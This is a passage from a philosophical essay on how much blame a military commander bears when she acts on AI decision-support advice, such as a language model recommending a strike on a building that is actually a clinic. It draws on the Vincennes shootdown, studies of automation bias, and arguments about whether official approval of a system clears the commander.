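Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, describes an operator who is only formally in control. He imagines a future version of the guns that defend ships against missiles. It has to engage 1,000 targets less than 500 metres away within five seconds, and it fires only while an operator holds down a button. She therefore approves every shot, but Simpson highly doubts that she is responsible for the strikes in a way that would make her liable for mistakes. A military might find it useful to have someone to hold liable, but he thinks that holding her liable would be exploiting her.

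The operator has five thousandths of a second for each target. If one of them is a rescue helicopter, she cannot pick it out, so she has no guidance control over that shot, though she does control whether the gun fires at all. If someone had warned her about the helicopter, we could ask why she pressed the button, but the answer might be that the ship would otherwise have sunk.

Little of this applies to a commander who has twenty minutes to decide about one building. She has 240,000 times as long, which is enough to question a patrol. If the operator hesitates, the missiles hit the ship, whereas if the commander lets the twenty minutes run out, some enemy officers may drive away. Losing that chance matters, but a shortage of time does not by itself force her to fire.

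A commander who receives hundreds of recommendations a day is closer to the operator. Suppose 300 arrive during a twelve-hour shift and a proper check takes fifteen minutes. Working one at a time, she can check only 48, leaving 252 unchecked. She can refuse any one recommendation but cannot consider them all, so her real control is over the rule she applies to the unchecked ones. If she chooses to approve them, she is responsible for that policy and its foreseeable mistakes. If her superiors demand 300 strikes a day, they have taken much of this choice from her.

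Simpson argues that advice can also erode responsibility by being too surprising to judge. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human would play only once in 10,000 times. Expert commentators were baffled, but later commentary treated the move as decisive. A military system might similarly recommend sending a tank into streets where any officer would send infantry. The commander cannot see why, and if she overrules the system she may throw away a victory. Simpson thinks that she has only its general reliability to go by, so she bears less responsibility if the plan fails. (He also thinks that official approval of the system shifts blame away from her, which is a separate question.)

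This argument has some force for manoeuvres, although the commander could still ask her scouts whether enemy infantry are waiting in those streets. It does not help her with the clinic, because that recommendation was unsurprising. The clinic looked like a target her own staff might have proposed, and she knew how to check such targets.

### The shooting-down of Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (Hew, 2017) uses the case to argue that a command system can deprive a commander of moral agency, the capacity to deserve praise or blame for what she does.

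Hew starts from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese receives cards with Chinese symbols, looks up each one in a rulebook, and passes out the cards it prescribes. His answers make sense to people outside, but he understands none of them. Hew thinks that a commander who handled the symbols on a display in this way would not be a moral agent. He therefore requires that she think about what the symbols mean and be able to find out whether they are true, which includes checking that the sensors are working and that her crew are using them properly.

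Hew describes two mistakes aboard the Vincennes. The airliner took off at 10:17 from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The crew queried the airliner with equipment that sends a coded signal and receives an aircraft's reply, and the airliner replied with a code generally associated with civilian flights. At 10:20 the equipment picked up a code that Iranian military aircraft regularly used, and the display showed this code beside the airliner's symbol. The most plausible explanation, which nobody has officially confirmed, is that the equipment was still querying the area around the airport and a military aircraft there replied.

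The second mistake arose from a change of track number. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, then adopted 4131, the number that another American ship, the USS Sides, was using for the same aircraft. By 10:22 the airliner was less than 20 nautical miles away. The captain asked what 4474 was doing, and at least one crew member apparently typed in that number. But 4474 now belonged to another aircraft, which was descending over the Gulf of Oman. As a result, the crew may have believed that the approaching aircraft was descending too.

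They had the means to check both points. They could have aimed the equipment at the airliner's current position and queried it again, looked it up under its new number, or asked the crew of the Sides what they were seeing. Each check might have taken only seconds. But the aircraft had gone from the runway to within 20 nautical miles of their ship in about five minutes, and nothing in Hew's account suggests that the display alerted anyone to a problem.

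The case supports Hew's recommendations to designers better than it supports his claim about moral agency. He found that information lost its meaning as it passed between people and machines. He had also expected to find that the command centre made people process symbols without thinking about their meaning, but he concedes that this is extremely hard to diagnose. The captain seems to have understood his own question but lacked a true answer to it. This may excuse him under the epistemic condition, but it does not mean that he had stopped being a moral agent. Hew's second condition is also too strong, because someone who cannot verify a report can still notice that she cannot and decide what to do about it. Hew himself says that a commander who can validate her sensors but chooses not to is responsible for her ignorance.

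Still, the second condition describes advice from a language model fairly well. Hew has in mind a commander who understands what she reads, perhaps because it is in plain English, but cannot find out whether it is true. A language model can also make a mistake much like the one with the military code. The display had joined a real aircraft to a real code from somewhere else, and a model can combine two accurate reports about different buildings in one sentence, as if they described the same building.

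Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, draw almost the opposite lesson from the Vincennes. They write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Hew's account is less favourable to the system, because in it the display also showed the crew a military code. Each account is probably right about part of what happened. If the crew did dismiss correct information, the captain's problem was not that he deferred too much to a machine.

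### How often people defer to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, and the opposite tendency is called algorithm aversion. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) warns that the human who approves a system's output may be "ornamental", and notes that people defer more to such systems under the pressure and stress typical of war.

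*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early large study, dating from 2022, of such advice in a military setting. The study asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Each person had seven or ten seconds, and then usually received advice, sometimes wrong, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. After the algorithm's advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those who knew somewhat more and 16% for those who knew most. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure how easily the advice swayed people, and only indirectly how biased they were.

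Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough to check the advice, the cadets wrongly followed the algorithm in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the algorithm was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. After adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The cadets were also more willing to change their answers when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests that they paid attention to its likely reliability.

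This is encouraging, but the cadets were judging wings and tails in a course survey, with nobody's life at stake. The adviser wasn't a language model and gave no reasons. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of the trials, so military training had not made the cadets any better at accepting it.

Advice that comes with evidence may be harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians 16 questions each about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical sources. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

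In 48 cases a physician was right and the model wrong. When none of the passages seemed to support the model, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the passages at random, so the questions with convincing passages may have been harder. Still, the result should worry anyone who expects stated reasons to protect a commander from wrong advice. The aerials and the generator at the clinic are real, but they support the recommendation without settling it, much as a passage can be about the right disease without settling the diagnosis.

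Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors reached the wrong answer in 66% of cases when an AI label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for people recruited online. Some would have been wrong anyway, but people who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI help were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

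### Whether a known bias excuses

Trained people often give way to wrong advice, but the physicians who kept their correct answers show that this tendency is not an inability to refuse. It still seems harsh to blame one officer for giving way, since she did not choose this bias and may not notice it. Fischer and Ravizza make a stronger claim about ability. They say that if a decision process can react to one reason for acting differently, it can react to any such reason. Many critics reject this, and it seems too strong. An exhausted officer might cancel a strike when a medic shouts over the radio, yet be unable to react to an old date in small type.

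A commander who knows about the bias has less of an excuse, because she can prepare for it. Resolving to be careful when the recommendation arrives will protect her little, since she cannot feel the bias. She can do more beforehand, just as a forgetful doctor can ask a colleague to back him up. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people over-rely on AI less often when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. This is a further reason for a commander to have an analyst judge a building before seeing the model's label.

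Precautions like this require so little effort that a commander who knows about the bias and takes none has little excuse. But they do not always work. Chanda's physicians also committed to an answer first, and many still gave it up, though without a comparison group we can't tell whether they would have done worse without doing so. A commander who took such precautions and was misled anyway deserves much less blame, and perhaps none.

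Her army has a stronger duty than she does, because it designs the screens and the training. *Trusting the Tool* also reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. This is another reason to show the source and date beside every claim. An army could also plant wrong recommendations in exercises and tell each officer how many she caught. An army that never does this can hardly expect its officers to know how easily they defer.

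A commander should not simply learn to distrust the model, since the cadets already rejected a lot of good advice. If a later model correctly identifies a building her staff want to attack as a clinic, a commander who has trained herself to overrule the model may kill patients she could have spared by following its advice.

### Signs that refusal was a real option

Someone judging the commander afterwards cannot observe how open her mind was, but can find out what would have happened if she had refused the advice.

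Whether the commander had enough time is the easiest thing to establish. She needed enough, after allowing for her other duties, to make at least one check that could have changed her decision. The source of the deadline also matters. In the clinic case, it came from the model.

A commander can refuse more easily if she has an alternative plan, such as keeping a drone over the building or blocking the road with a patrol. If she has nothing else to order, she will feel that she is abandoning her soldiers. A list of three courses of action may not include a real alternative if the same model generated them all from the same file, because all three may be ways of attacking the same clinic. At least one option should be to wait, with an honest estimate of the risks of waiting.

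To refuse the advice, a commander also needs the authority to delay. If only a general can postpone a strike and he takes an hour to answer, a commander with twenty minutes to decide cannot get a delay in time. Small features of the software can also make refusal harder. If approving a strike takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, a tired officer has a reason to approve it that has nothing to do with the target. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that such differences in effort affect what people do.

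Penalties for disagreeing are harder to detect, since few armies would put them in writing. One can ask what happened to the last officer who refused, or whether the division ranks its brigades by number of strikes. The rejection rate is another clue. If the model is wrong on 5% of its targets, 300 recommendations will contain about 15 mistakes. If a brigade approved all 300, its officers either weren't checking or didn't feel free to act on what they found. As Kahn and colleagues point out, when an army's procedures tell people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior leaders, not with the individual's bias.

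Pressure of this kind usually reduces blame without removing it. A commander who fears a bad report has a much weaker excuse than one who fears a firing squad, because a career matters far less than the lives of the people in a building she has not checked. If she knew before the battle that her division punished refusals, she also had time to object before she had to decide on any strike. Her superior, who could have ended the penalty with a single order, is responsible for the strikes that she and others approved because of it.

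## Whether official approval of the system clears the commander

The superiors who press a commander to act quickly have usually also approved the model she relies on. After the strike on the clinic, she could say that specialists had tested the model, that her army had told her to use it, and that she had followed every instruction. Simpson thinks this kind of defence succeeds. If he is right, most of what she failed to check or know makes no difference to how much she is to blame.

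### Simpson's argument

His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The most valuable advice from an advanced system will sometimes look wrong to experts.
2. A commander cannot judge such advice on its merits, because it contradicts the principles she would judge it by. She can go only by the system's general reliability.
3. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of the people who developed, bought and approved the system.
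4. Nobody deserves blame for a bad result that came from trusting other people to do their job, as long as she used the system as they directed. (Simpson relies on this premise without stating it.)
5. So a commander who follows the guidance does not deserve blame if the advice turns out badly, and she does not deserve praise if it turns out well.

Simpson adds that he began with surprising advice only to make the point easier to see. He thinks official approval also clears a commander who acts on advice that any human officer might have given. The recommendation to strike the clinic surprised nobody, so his view would cover it too.

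Simpson compares the commander to a doctor. If diagnostic systems outperformed doctors, a doctor would have to check that the system suited the case and then simply adopt its recommendation. Militaries have celebrated Napoleon and Nelson for their instinctive grasp of battle, but Simpson expects such fame to disappear once machines supply the plans.

### Whether the best advice looks wrong

Simpson's evidence that good advice can look wrong comes mostly from games. He describes AlphaGo's surprising move 37 against Lee Sedol and simulated dogfights in which an AI pilot beat a human 5–0. The AI often won by flying straight at the human and firing, a manoeuvre so dangerous that human pilots may not practise it.

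AlphaGo's moves looked strange partly because it maximised its chance of winning, whatever the margin. It would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one, whereas human players like a wide margin as a sign that they are safe. This difference hardly matters in Go, but Simpson points out that in real life a great deal depends on what a system tries to maximise. A system built to maximise the chance of taking the town might propose a brilliant plan that ignores the clinic. A commander who receives strange advice therefore has to consider whether it is brilliant, mistaken, or a good way to achieve the wrong goal.

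A later version of AlphaGo learned by playing 4.9 million games against itself, each with a clear winner. An army can't fight the same war millions of times to find out which odd plans work. Simpson's first premise is still plausible, but a commander can't use it to tell brilliant advice from the rest.

### What general reliability can tell her

Simpson's second premise leaves out the fact that the commander also knows the advice is surprising. As with the sites with old records, a low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate among surprising recommendations. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations were bad (5%). Staff officers thought 900 were sensible, and 18 of those were bad (2%). The other 100 seemed odd to them, and 32 of those were bad (32%). A commander who applies the overall rate to an odd recommendation underestimates the risk more than sixfold. She might still follow it,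 since 68 of the 100 were good and some of those may have won battles. But she needs the right figure to make that decision, and an army can obtain it by asking officers to write down, before they learn how the advice turned out, what they would have done.

It is often unclear what would count as an error in a plan. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary from the US Army War College, argues that reliability scores work well for a model that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can in principle check its answers and retrain it. The scores help least with plans and with predictions of what the enemy intends. Even the best available plan may fail, and a plan may succeed despite resting on a coincidence in the data. Simpson similarly concedes in a note that nobody can find out how the rejected plan would have gone. This weakens his argument, because he most needs the commander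 to rely on measured reliability when a plan is surprising.

Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which do not. Whether the building is a command post is a puzzle. The army's testers could have measured how often the model gets such puzzles right, so their approval might give the commander useful information. But if testers can check the model's answer by finding out what a building was, a patrol can often check it by looking at the building. So the commander has the least need to rely on approval for the questions where it is most informative, at least when she has a patrol nearby.

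### Whose job it is to establish reliability

No brigade commander can test a language model herself, and Simpson is right that testing is other people's job. But they cannot finish testing the model before it reaches her. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that reliability depends on the combat environment, and that a system that is worse than another on average can be better in a particular place. Simpson grants that the enemy also adapts. He quotes the military maxim that on operations the enemy has a vote, and he expects commanders to face the problem of trust repeatedly during a campaign.

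Suppose the testers approved the model in spring, when enemy headquarters used a lot of radio. By autumn the enemy's officers send messages by motorcycle, and the buildings with aerials and generators are mostly clinics. Although the testers did their job properly, the model now recommends missile strikes on clinics. The brigade is best placed to notice the change because its soldiers see the motorcycles. Wood and Rebera's point about rapid retraining raises a similar doubt, since the commander may be using a version that nobody approved.

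Simpson does leave the commander the task of confirming that the system suits the situation, and says that little will remain for her to do after that. He underestimates this task. In a war, she has to keep checking that the system still suits the situation, and much of that work is comparing the system's output with what her own people can see.

### Approved analysts and approved machines

Simpson's argument would also clear commanders who act on human intelligence. Armies train and certify their analysts, and they grade informants by past reliability. If approval by the responsible office is enough, a commander who strikes a building on a certified analyst's word does not deserve blame, even if she could have checked with a patrol at the gate and didn't.

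Simpson could accept part of this, because people do usually excuse an officer whom a competent analyst misled. He could also say that she works beside the captain every day, so judging him is partly her job, whereas judging the model is not. Neither answer excuses an officer who ignored an easy way to find out more. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter for a Pentagon institute, uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically the same as ordering fire on an unverified report.

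I think the argument goes wrong when it moves from surprising advice to ordinary advice. The first two premises do not apply to the clinic commander, who had a patrol to ask. Without them, all that remains is that other people had the job of approving the model. They did approve it, but they did not approve the strike and knew nothing about the building. Likewise, a doctor who gives a patient a drug without asking about allergies can't use the regulator's approval of the drug as an excuse.

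Simpson's comments on praise also count against him. Suppose another commander gets the same recommendation from the same approved model, asks the patrol who is getting out of the vehicles, learns that there are stretchers, and cancels the strike. She surely deserves praise. She followed the guidance as faithfully as the first commander did, so she must deserve praise for something the guidance left to her. Commanders can therefore also be blamed for how they handle what the guidance leaves to them.

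Official approval is best understood as evidence that the system's advice is reliable. The commander owes the patients in a clinic a duty not to kill them carelessly, and her army cannot release her from it, just as an employer cannot release an employee from a promise she made to a neighbour. But the army can give her good reason to believe that the building she is considering striking is not a clinic. If its testers have recently measured the model's accuracy on similar buildings in the region and told her the results, she may be entirely blameless in relying on the model when nobody can check the building directly.

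### Risk to soldiers and risk to civilians

Approval can do more than provide evidence when the people at risk are soldiers. Simpson observes that a plan no human would have chosen nearly always moves danger from some soldiers to others, often without their noticing. If a tank goes into streets where infantry would normally go, the infantry are safer and the crew are not. In medicine, he says, a patient may refuse a treatment whose basis nobody can explain, even if this means a worse result, because the risk is the patient's own. Soldiers in a professional army gave their consent when they joined, and part of what they agreed to was to run serious risks under orders. (Conscripts agreed to no such thing.)

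An army has some authority to decide that its soldiers will run the risks of a new system. If a tank burns after its commander follows the system's advice, the commander can tell the crew's families that the army had tested the system, judged that it would save lives overall, and ordered its officers to use it. This is a partial answer if the danger was necessary. Simpson says superiors owe it to their soldiers to expose them only to necessary danger.

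The patients and nurses never joined an armed force, and the army that fired on them has no authority over them. It would be strange to tell their families that the army had decided they should run this risk.

In earlier work with a colleague, Simpson set two limits on autonomous weapons. They must endanger civilians less than an army without such weapons would, and as little as technology allows. If we apply the second limit to advice, it is hard to justify skipping an independent check such as the patrol. In the invented figures for sites with old records, such a check cut the chance of hitting a wrong site from 20% to 2.6%. An army that approves a model for choosing targets without requiring a check where one is possible has not kept the risk to civilians as low as it could.

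### When nobody is to blame, and whether she must comply

Simpson thinks some person or institution must always answer for such deaths, but sometimes nobody deserves blame for them. This can happen when a system's expected benefits are large enough to justify its risk to innocent people and everyone involved has done their part properly. He is probably right. Suppose the testers measured the model's errors on clinics, the army required an independent check, and a patrol watched the building for an hour. The patrol saw only armed officers because the enemy had set up a headquarters in front of a ward that nobody could see. If patients then die, it is hard to find anyone who should have acted differently.

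Armies will like the conclusion that nobody was to blame, and they hold most of the evidence. Outsiders therefore have good reason to ask for the system's test results before believing it.

Simpson's most demanding claim is that commanders may have a duty to follow a system's advice. Unlike a patient, who may give up a better outcome to have a treatment explained, a commander may not accept a worse campaign outcome for the comfort of understanding her advice. If her army knows that a recommendation would achieve the objective better, with the least risk to her soldiers and to civilians, she has to follow it.

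If the army knows that a particular recommendation is better, a duty to follow it is hard to deny. But the army seldom knows this, because a system's general record does not establish that a given recommendation is right. A duty to follow good advice is also compatible with a duty to check it first. The claim is most convincing for warnings. If a model with a good record on protected buildings marks one as a clinic, a commander who wants to strike it anyway needs very strong evidence, because ignoring a correct warning kills patients, while following a wrong one usually means only a missed opportunity. Filler, who opposes Simpson on most points, agrees that a commander can do wrong by refusing a system that would have spared civilians.

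### The view that command responsibility cannot be delegated

According to Filler, no approval can relieve a commander of responsibility. He compares her to a naval captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship hits another through negligence. The navy still removes her from command because, in his view, command and responsibility cannot be separated. He fears that leaders will use AI as a "moral car wash", in which confidence scores and validation procedures make a killing feel authorised by the system instead of chosen by them.

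Filler also argues that a commander may overestimate what certification guarantees, because a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause unjustified harm. He imagines a system that has learned in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile, then is used in the countryside, where the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian life. He faults whoever relied on the certificate without considering the difference.

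The warning about certificates is fair, but the example of the sleeping captain does not show that she deserves blame. Navies have practical reasons to remove captains after collisions, since the rule gives every captain a motive to train her crew well and prevents long arguments about who was on watch. But the same rule can remove a captain who did nothing wrong. Suppose she had trained her officers superbly, and a healthy young lieutenant had a stroke at the wheel. The navy might still replace the captain, but hardly anyone would think worse of her as a person.

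Filler partly concedes this. He says that navies do not punish leaders for every failure, but remove those who have not built organisations that can act responsibly without constant supervision. A captain who fails in this way deserves blame, as anyone who neglects a duty does. If she has not failed in this way, the only remaining basis for holding her responsible is a convention attached to her rank.

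The convention still has some moral weight. She accepted command knowing its terms, so it is fair to make her give an account of the deaths and perhaps to take the command away. Procurement officials can't give that account for her, because they don't know why she thought twenty minutes was too little time to wait for a patrol. So she can't delegate her duty to answer for the deaths, even though her blameworthiness depends on what she did.

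Filler also argues that a commander has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to a system unless she understands how and why it reaches its recommendations and can explain when it is and isn't reliable. Nobody could meet the first requirement with a language model. The second is reasonable, but an army that cannot tell her when the model is reliable has made it impossible for her to meet it.

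*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon is blameworthy for the harm it does because she could have left it switched off and could foresee that it might make errors. This argument is too broad, because it would also blame a nurse for any harm done by an infusion pump she switches on, since she too has a choice and knows that pumps can fail. We blame the nurse only if the risk was too high or she skipped a precaution, and official testing is relevant to both.

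### Limits set before use

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can secure control and responsibility through decisions they make beforehand. His example is a weapon that hunts tanks using radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large tractor. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers are asleep but enemy tanks are still deployed. She can also limit how long it operates and require matching readings from several sensors before it fires. She cannot intervene after launch, but the weapon remains under her control, as a grenade does after a soldier throws it through a window. If it destroys a bulldozer anyway, she accepted that risk when she launched it.

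Wood calls such weapons will-extending, because they carry out what a person has already decided. He contrasts them with will-offloading systems, to which people hand over the decision, and his main example is software that advises commanders. The officer who sends out the tank hunter has to think about bystanders before anything happens, whereas an officer with an advice system hears its answer first, and that answer influences all her later thinking. Wood says that if she merely defers, she stops acting as an agent. Like Brand and Nannini's similar claim, this goes too far, because she chose to defer.

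Wood allows that design and training can stop advice systems from having this effect. A commander could use the method Wood recommends for weapons and set limits on advice before any arrives. She might decide in the morning that she will not strike a building on the model's advice if the building's record is more than a month old, or if nobody has looked at the building that day. She would make this decision while rested, with no attractive target on the screen. If she kept to her limits and a mistake still got through, she could defend herself by explaining why the limits were reasonable, which is a much better defense than pointing to the model's approval.

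The method works less well for a language model than for the tank hunter. The tank hunter has a known weakness, and farms are easy to find on a map. A language model's weaknesses are harder to list, so a commander cannot be sure that her limits exclude the dangerous cases. A broad rule, such as requiring someone to look at every building, protects people against errors she has not thought of. It also prevents more strikes, and her superiors may not let her keep it.

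Wood and Simpson both emphasise decisions made before the battle, but they disagree about who is responsible for them. Simpson sees them as mainly the institution's decisions, so responsibility shifts from the commander to the institution. Wood holds that the person who sends out the weapon has to set its limits, so she remains responsible. Either can be right about a particular case, depending on who actually had the power to set the limits.

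### What remains when blame does not

Suppose the commander did everything right. The army had tested the model on such buildings and told her the results, no patrol was within reach, and officers in the building seemed about to direct an attack on her soldiers. If the clinic burns, nobody can fairly blame her, but it would still be disturbing if she were indifferent to what happened.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which is regret about something as one's own act, whether or not one was at fault. No spectator feels this, not even a passenger in the cab. The driver's friends will rightly try to comfort him and tell him that he could not have helped it, but they would have doubts about him if he accepted this too easily.

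Official approval of the model does not make the commander a bystander, because she gave the order, though she may be tempted to see herself as one when the model recommended the strike and the army approved the model. She is more closely connected to the deaths than the lorry driver in Bernard Williams's example, who accidentally runs over a child, because she meant to kill the people in the building.

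Agent-regret is easy to confuse with guilt. Filler writes that even justified killing leaves a "moral remainder", and that guilt and hesitation show that a leader takes responsibility seriously. He mostly means leaders who knowingly do harm to prevent something worse. The blameless commander did not choose to kill patients, so guilt would rest on a false belief about what she did, but regret would not. A humane army would help her tell the two apart and would not treat her distress as evidence against her.

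Some worry that official approval weakens officers' guilt in advance and makes them careless. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people avoid guilt by sharing the burden of a decision with a machine or with the chain of command that authorised it. In their experiment, 81 Australian military cadets watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and chose whether to shoot or hold fire. Some films carried correct or incorrect labels of the kind that image-recognition software produces. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' choices, apparently because they trusted their own eyes. This is mildly reassuring about cases in which an officer can see the target, but it is little evidence about a commander who has only the model's text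 to read.

The army has a duty to repair the damage, but the commander also has duties of her own. The army's approval of the system doesn't remove them, because none of them depends on her having been at fault. She should tell the victims' families what she knows, including that a model recommended the strike, since they may never hear it from anyone else. She can apologize without admitting a fault she did not commit, by saying that she ordered the strike, that it killed people who had done nothing to deserve it, and that she is sorry. Her most urgent duty is to report the mistake, because other brigades may be using the same model that night, whereas a captain's error usually affects only one brigade.

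### Taking responsibility in advance

The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks it is a virtue to take somewhat more responsibility for the results of one's actions than one's blame requires, much as a generous person gives more than she owes. Some writers on military AI want a formal arrangement for taking responsibility in this way.

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed the best-known version in 2022, for autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The people who design, build and use such a weapon would knowingly accept moral responsibility beforehand for whatever it does, including what they could not foresee. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit", and it has to be voluntary. They also want armies to buy interpretable systems, train decision-makers thoroughly, audit the weapons and provide remedies for mistakes. They restrict the gambit to non-lethal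 weapons, because with lethal ones a person would be gambling with other people's lives.

The clinic commander could not take the gambit under its own conditions, because nobody can interpret the model and the missile is lethal. But an army might well ask her to sign something similar, so it matters whether the idea is sound.

Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, replies that the proposal may fail in practice, partly because armies might not enforce it. In August 2021 an American drone in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first defended the strike and then called it a tragic mistake, but punished nobody. Chomanski also quotes a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found that American military justice depends largely on soldiers' own accounts and on commanders, who decide whether a case goes to trial and may have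 reasons to suppress it. An officer who accepted responsibility in such a system would probably face no consequences.

If armies did enforce it, Chomanski expects they would be too cautious. He compares armies with the US drug regulator, the FDA, which is blamed for harmful drugs it approves but not for deaths that earlier approval would have prevented. In the early 1980s, the head of an FDA team was ready to approve a new kind of insulin after four months, when reviews took over two and a half years on average. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Officers who fear blame might likewise leave a system unused when it could save lives.

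The Kabul case is good evidence that a promise to accept responsibility can be empty. The army imposed no penalty, but that does not show that nobody was responsible. The worry about caution is weaker when an officer is deciding whether to fire a missile at an unchecked building, because somewhat more caution would often be welcome there. An army can also reduce the problem by asking officers to account for harm they could have prevented and didn't. Chomanski does not conclude that armies should give up the gambit, and asks for more research into which kind of error matters more.

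Nobody can become blameworthy just by agreeing to accept blame. A person can take on a debt by signing for it, so a woman who guarantees her brother's loan may have to repay it although she has done nothing wrong. But if a commander signs a statement accepting blame for every mistake the model makes, she is still innocent of any mistake she could not have prevented. By signing, she can take on a duty to explain the mistake, to help repair the harm, and to resign if things go badly. She might also deserve blame for signing, if she vouched for a system she knew nothing about.

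This limited arrangement can be fair if the commander has seen the test results, may refuse to use the model without harming her career, and can stop its use in her brigade when she sees it going wrong. She then has something like an owner's power over the model, and it is reasonable to expect owners to answer for what they own. If she has none of these, her signature only gives the army someone to name when journalists ask who was responsible. Holding her liable would then be exploitative, as Simpson says it would be for the operator of the ship's gun.

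The victims' families would gain little from a commander's signature taking responsibility in advance. They could be angry with her, but she could not tell them why the model recommended the clinic as a target or why anyone thought the model was fit for choosing targets. The officials who approved the model know much more about that, so an army that wants people to take responsibility in advance should ask those officials to sign before it asks the commander.

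## Dividing responsibility among the people who contributed

Several people contributed to the strike on the clinic besides the commander and the officials who approved the model. A clerk kept the old record of the building, engineers trained the model, and a staff officer reviewed the recommendation before the commander saw it. Each of them can blame the others. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gaps people attribute to AI come down to this familiar difficulty of dividing responsibility among many people, or else to the question of whether groups can be responsible. That fits the clinic fairly well, because the model only gave advice and people made the decisions.

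### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, writing about the many officials who contribute to a government's decisions. People usually blame either whoever is in charge or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson thinks both responses distort responsibility. He prefers to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome, and whether she acted under compulsion or in ignorance.

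Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart use the term more strictly. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, they apply it only where we can reasonably hold a group responsible but not any of its members. A case in which six people were plainly careless would not count, however long it took to sort out.

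People use the term for three situations. Sometimes nobody knew enough to see the danger, because each person had only one piece of the information. Sometimes nobody had enough control to prevent the harm, as when a clerk cannot stop a strike and the commander cannot get permission to delay it. And sometimes many people were at fault, but investigators cannot identify anyone whose fault made the difference.

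Opaque advice mostly worsens the lack of knowledge, since perhaps no one has considered the reports that the model combined as a whole. Opacity also makes it harder to find the fault afterwards, because the mistake could have come from the old record, the training or the wording of the request. Investigators can test some of these possibilities by changing the input and running the model again, if the army has kept the input and the same version of the model. Opacity has less effect on anyone's power to stop a strike, which depends mainly on time, rank and procedure.

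### What each contributor could know

In the clinic case, the relevant knowledge might be spread out like this:

| Contributor | Could know better than the others | Could not easily know |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk who kept the database | That the record dated from when the building was a telephone exchange | That a model would use the record to choose targets |
| Engineers who trained the model | What they trained it to do, and the weaknesses their own tests revealed | What was in the army's secret files |
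| Officials who approved it | How often it was wrong about sites with old records | Which sites a brigade would ask about |
| General who set the tempo | How many strikes he demanded, and how few people were available to check them | Which checks the staff skipped to keep up |
| Staff officer who reviewed the target | How closely he had read the file | Whether anyone else had read it more closely |
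| Commander who gave the order | Where her patrols were, and how urgent the threat was | The error rate for old records, if nobody had told her |

The clerk, the officials and the commander each knew one of three facts that together would probably have prevented the strike: the record was old, the model was often wrong about sites with old records, and a patrol could see the gate. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) describes a similar pattern in public bodies, where the people who know about a defect may not be the people with the power to fix it.

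Thompson adds that the people with power often should have known. A senior official doesn't have to foresee a particular subordinate's mistake to be responsible for it, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should guard against them. Out-of-date records are surely one such fault. The officials who approved the model could have predicted that some brigade would ask about a building whose use had changed, even though they could not have known about this clinic.

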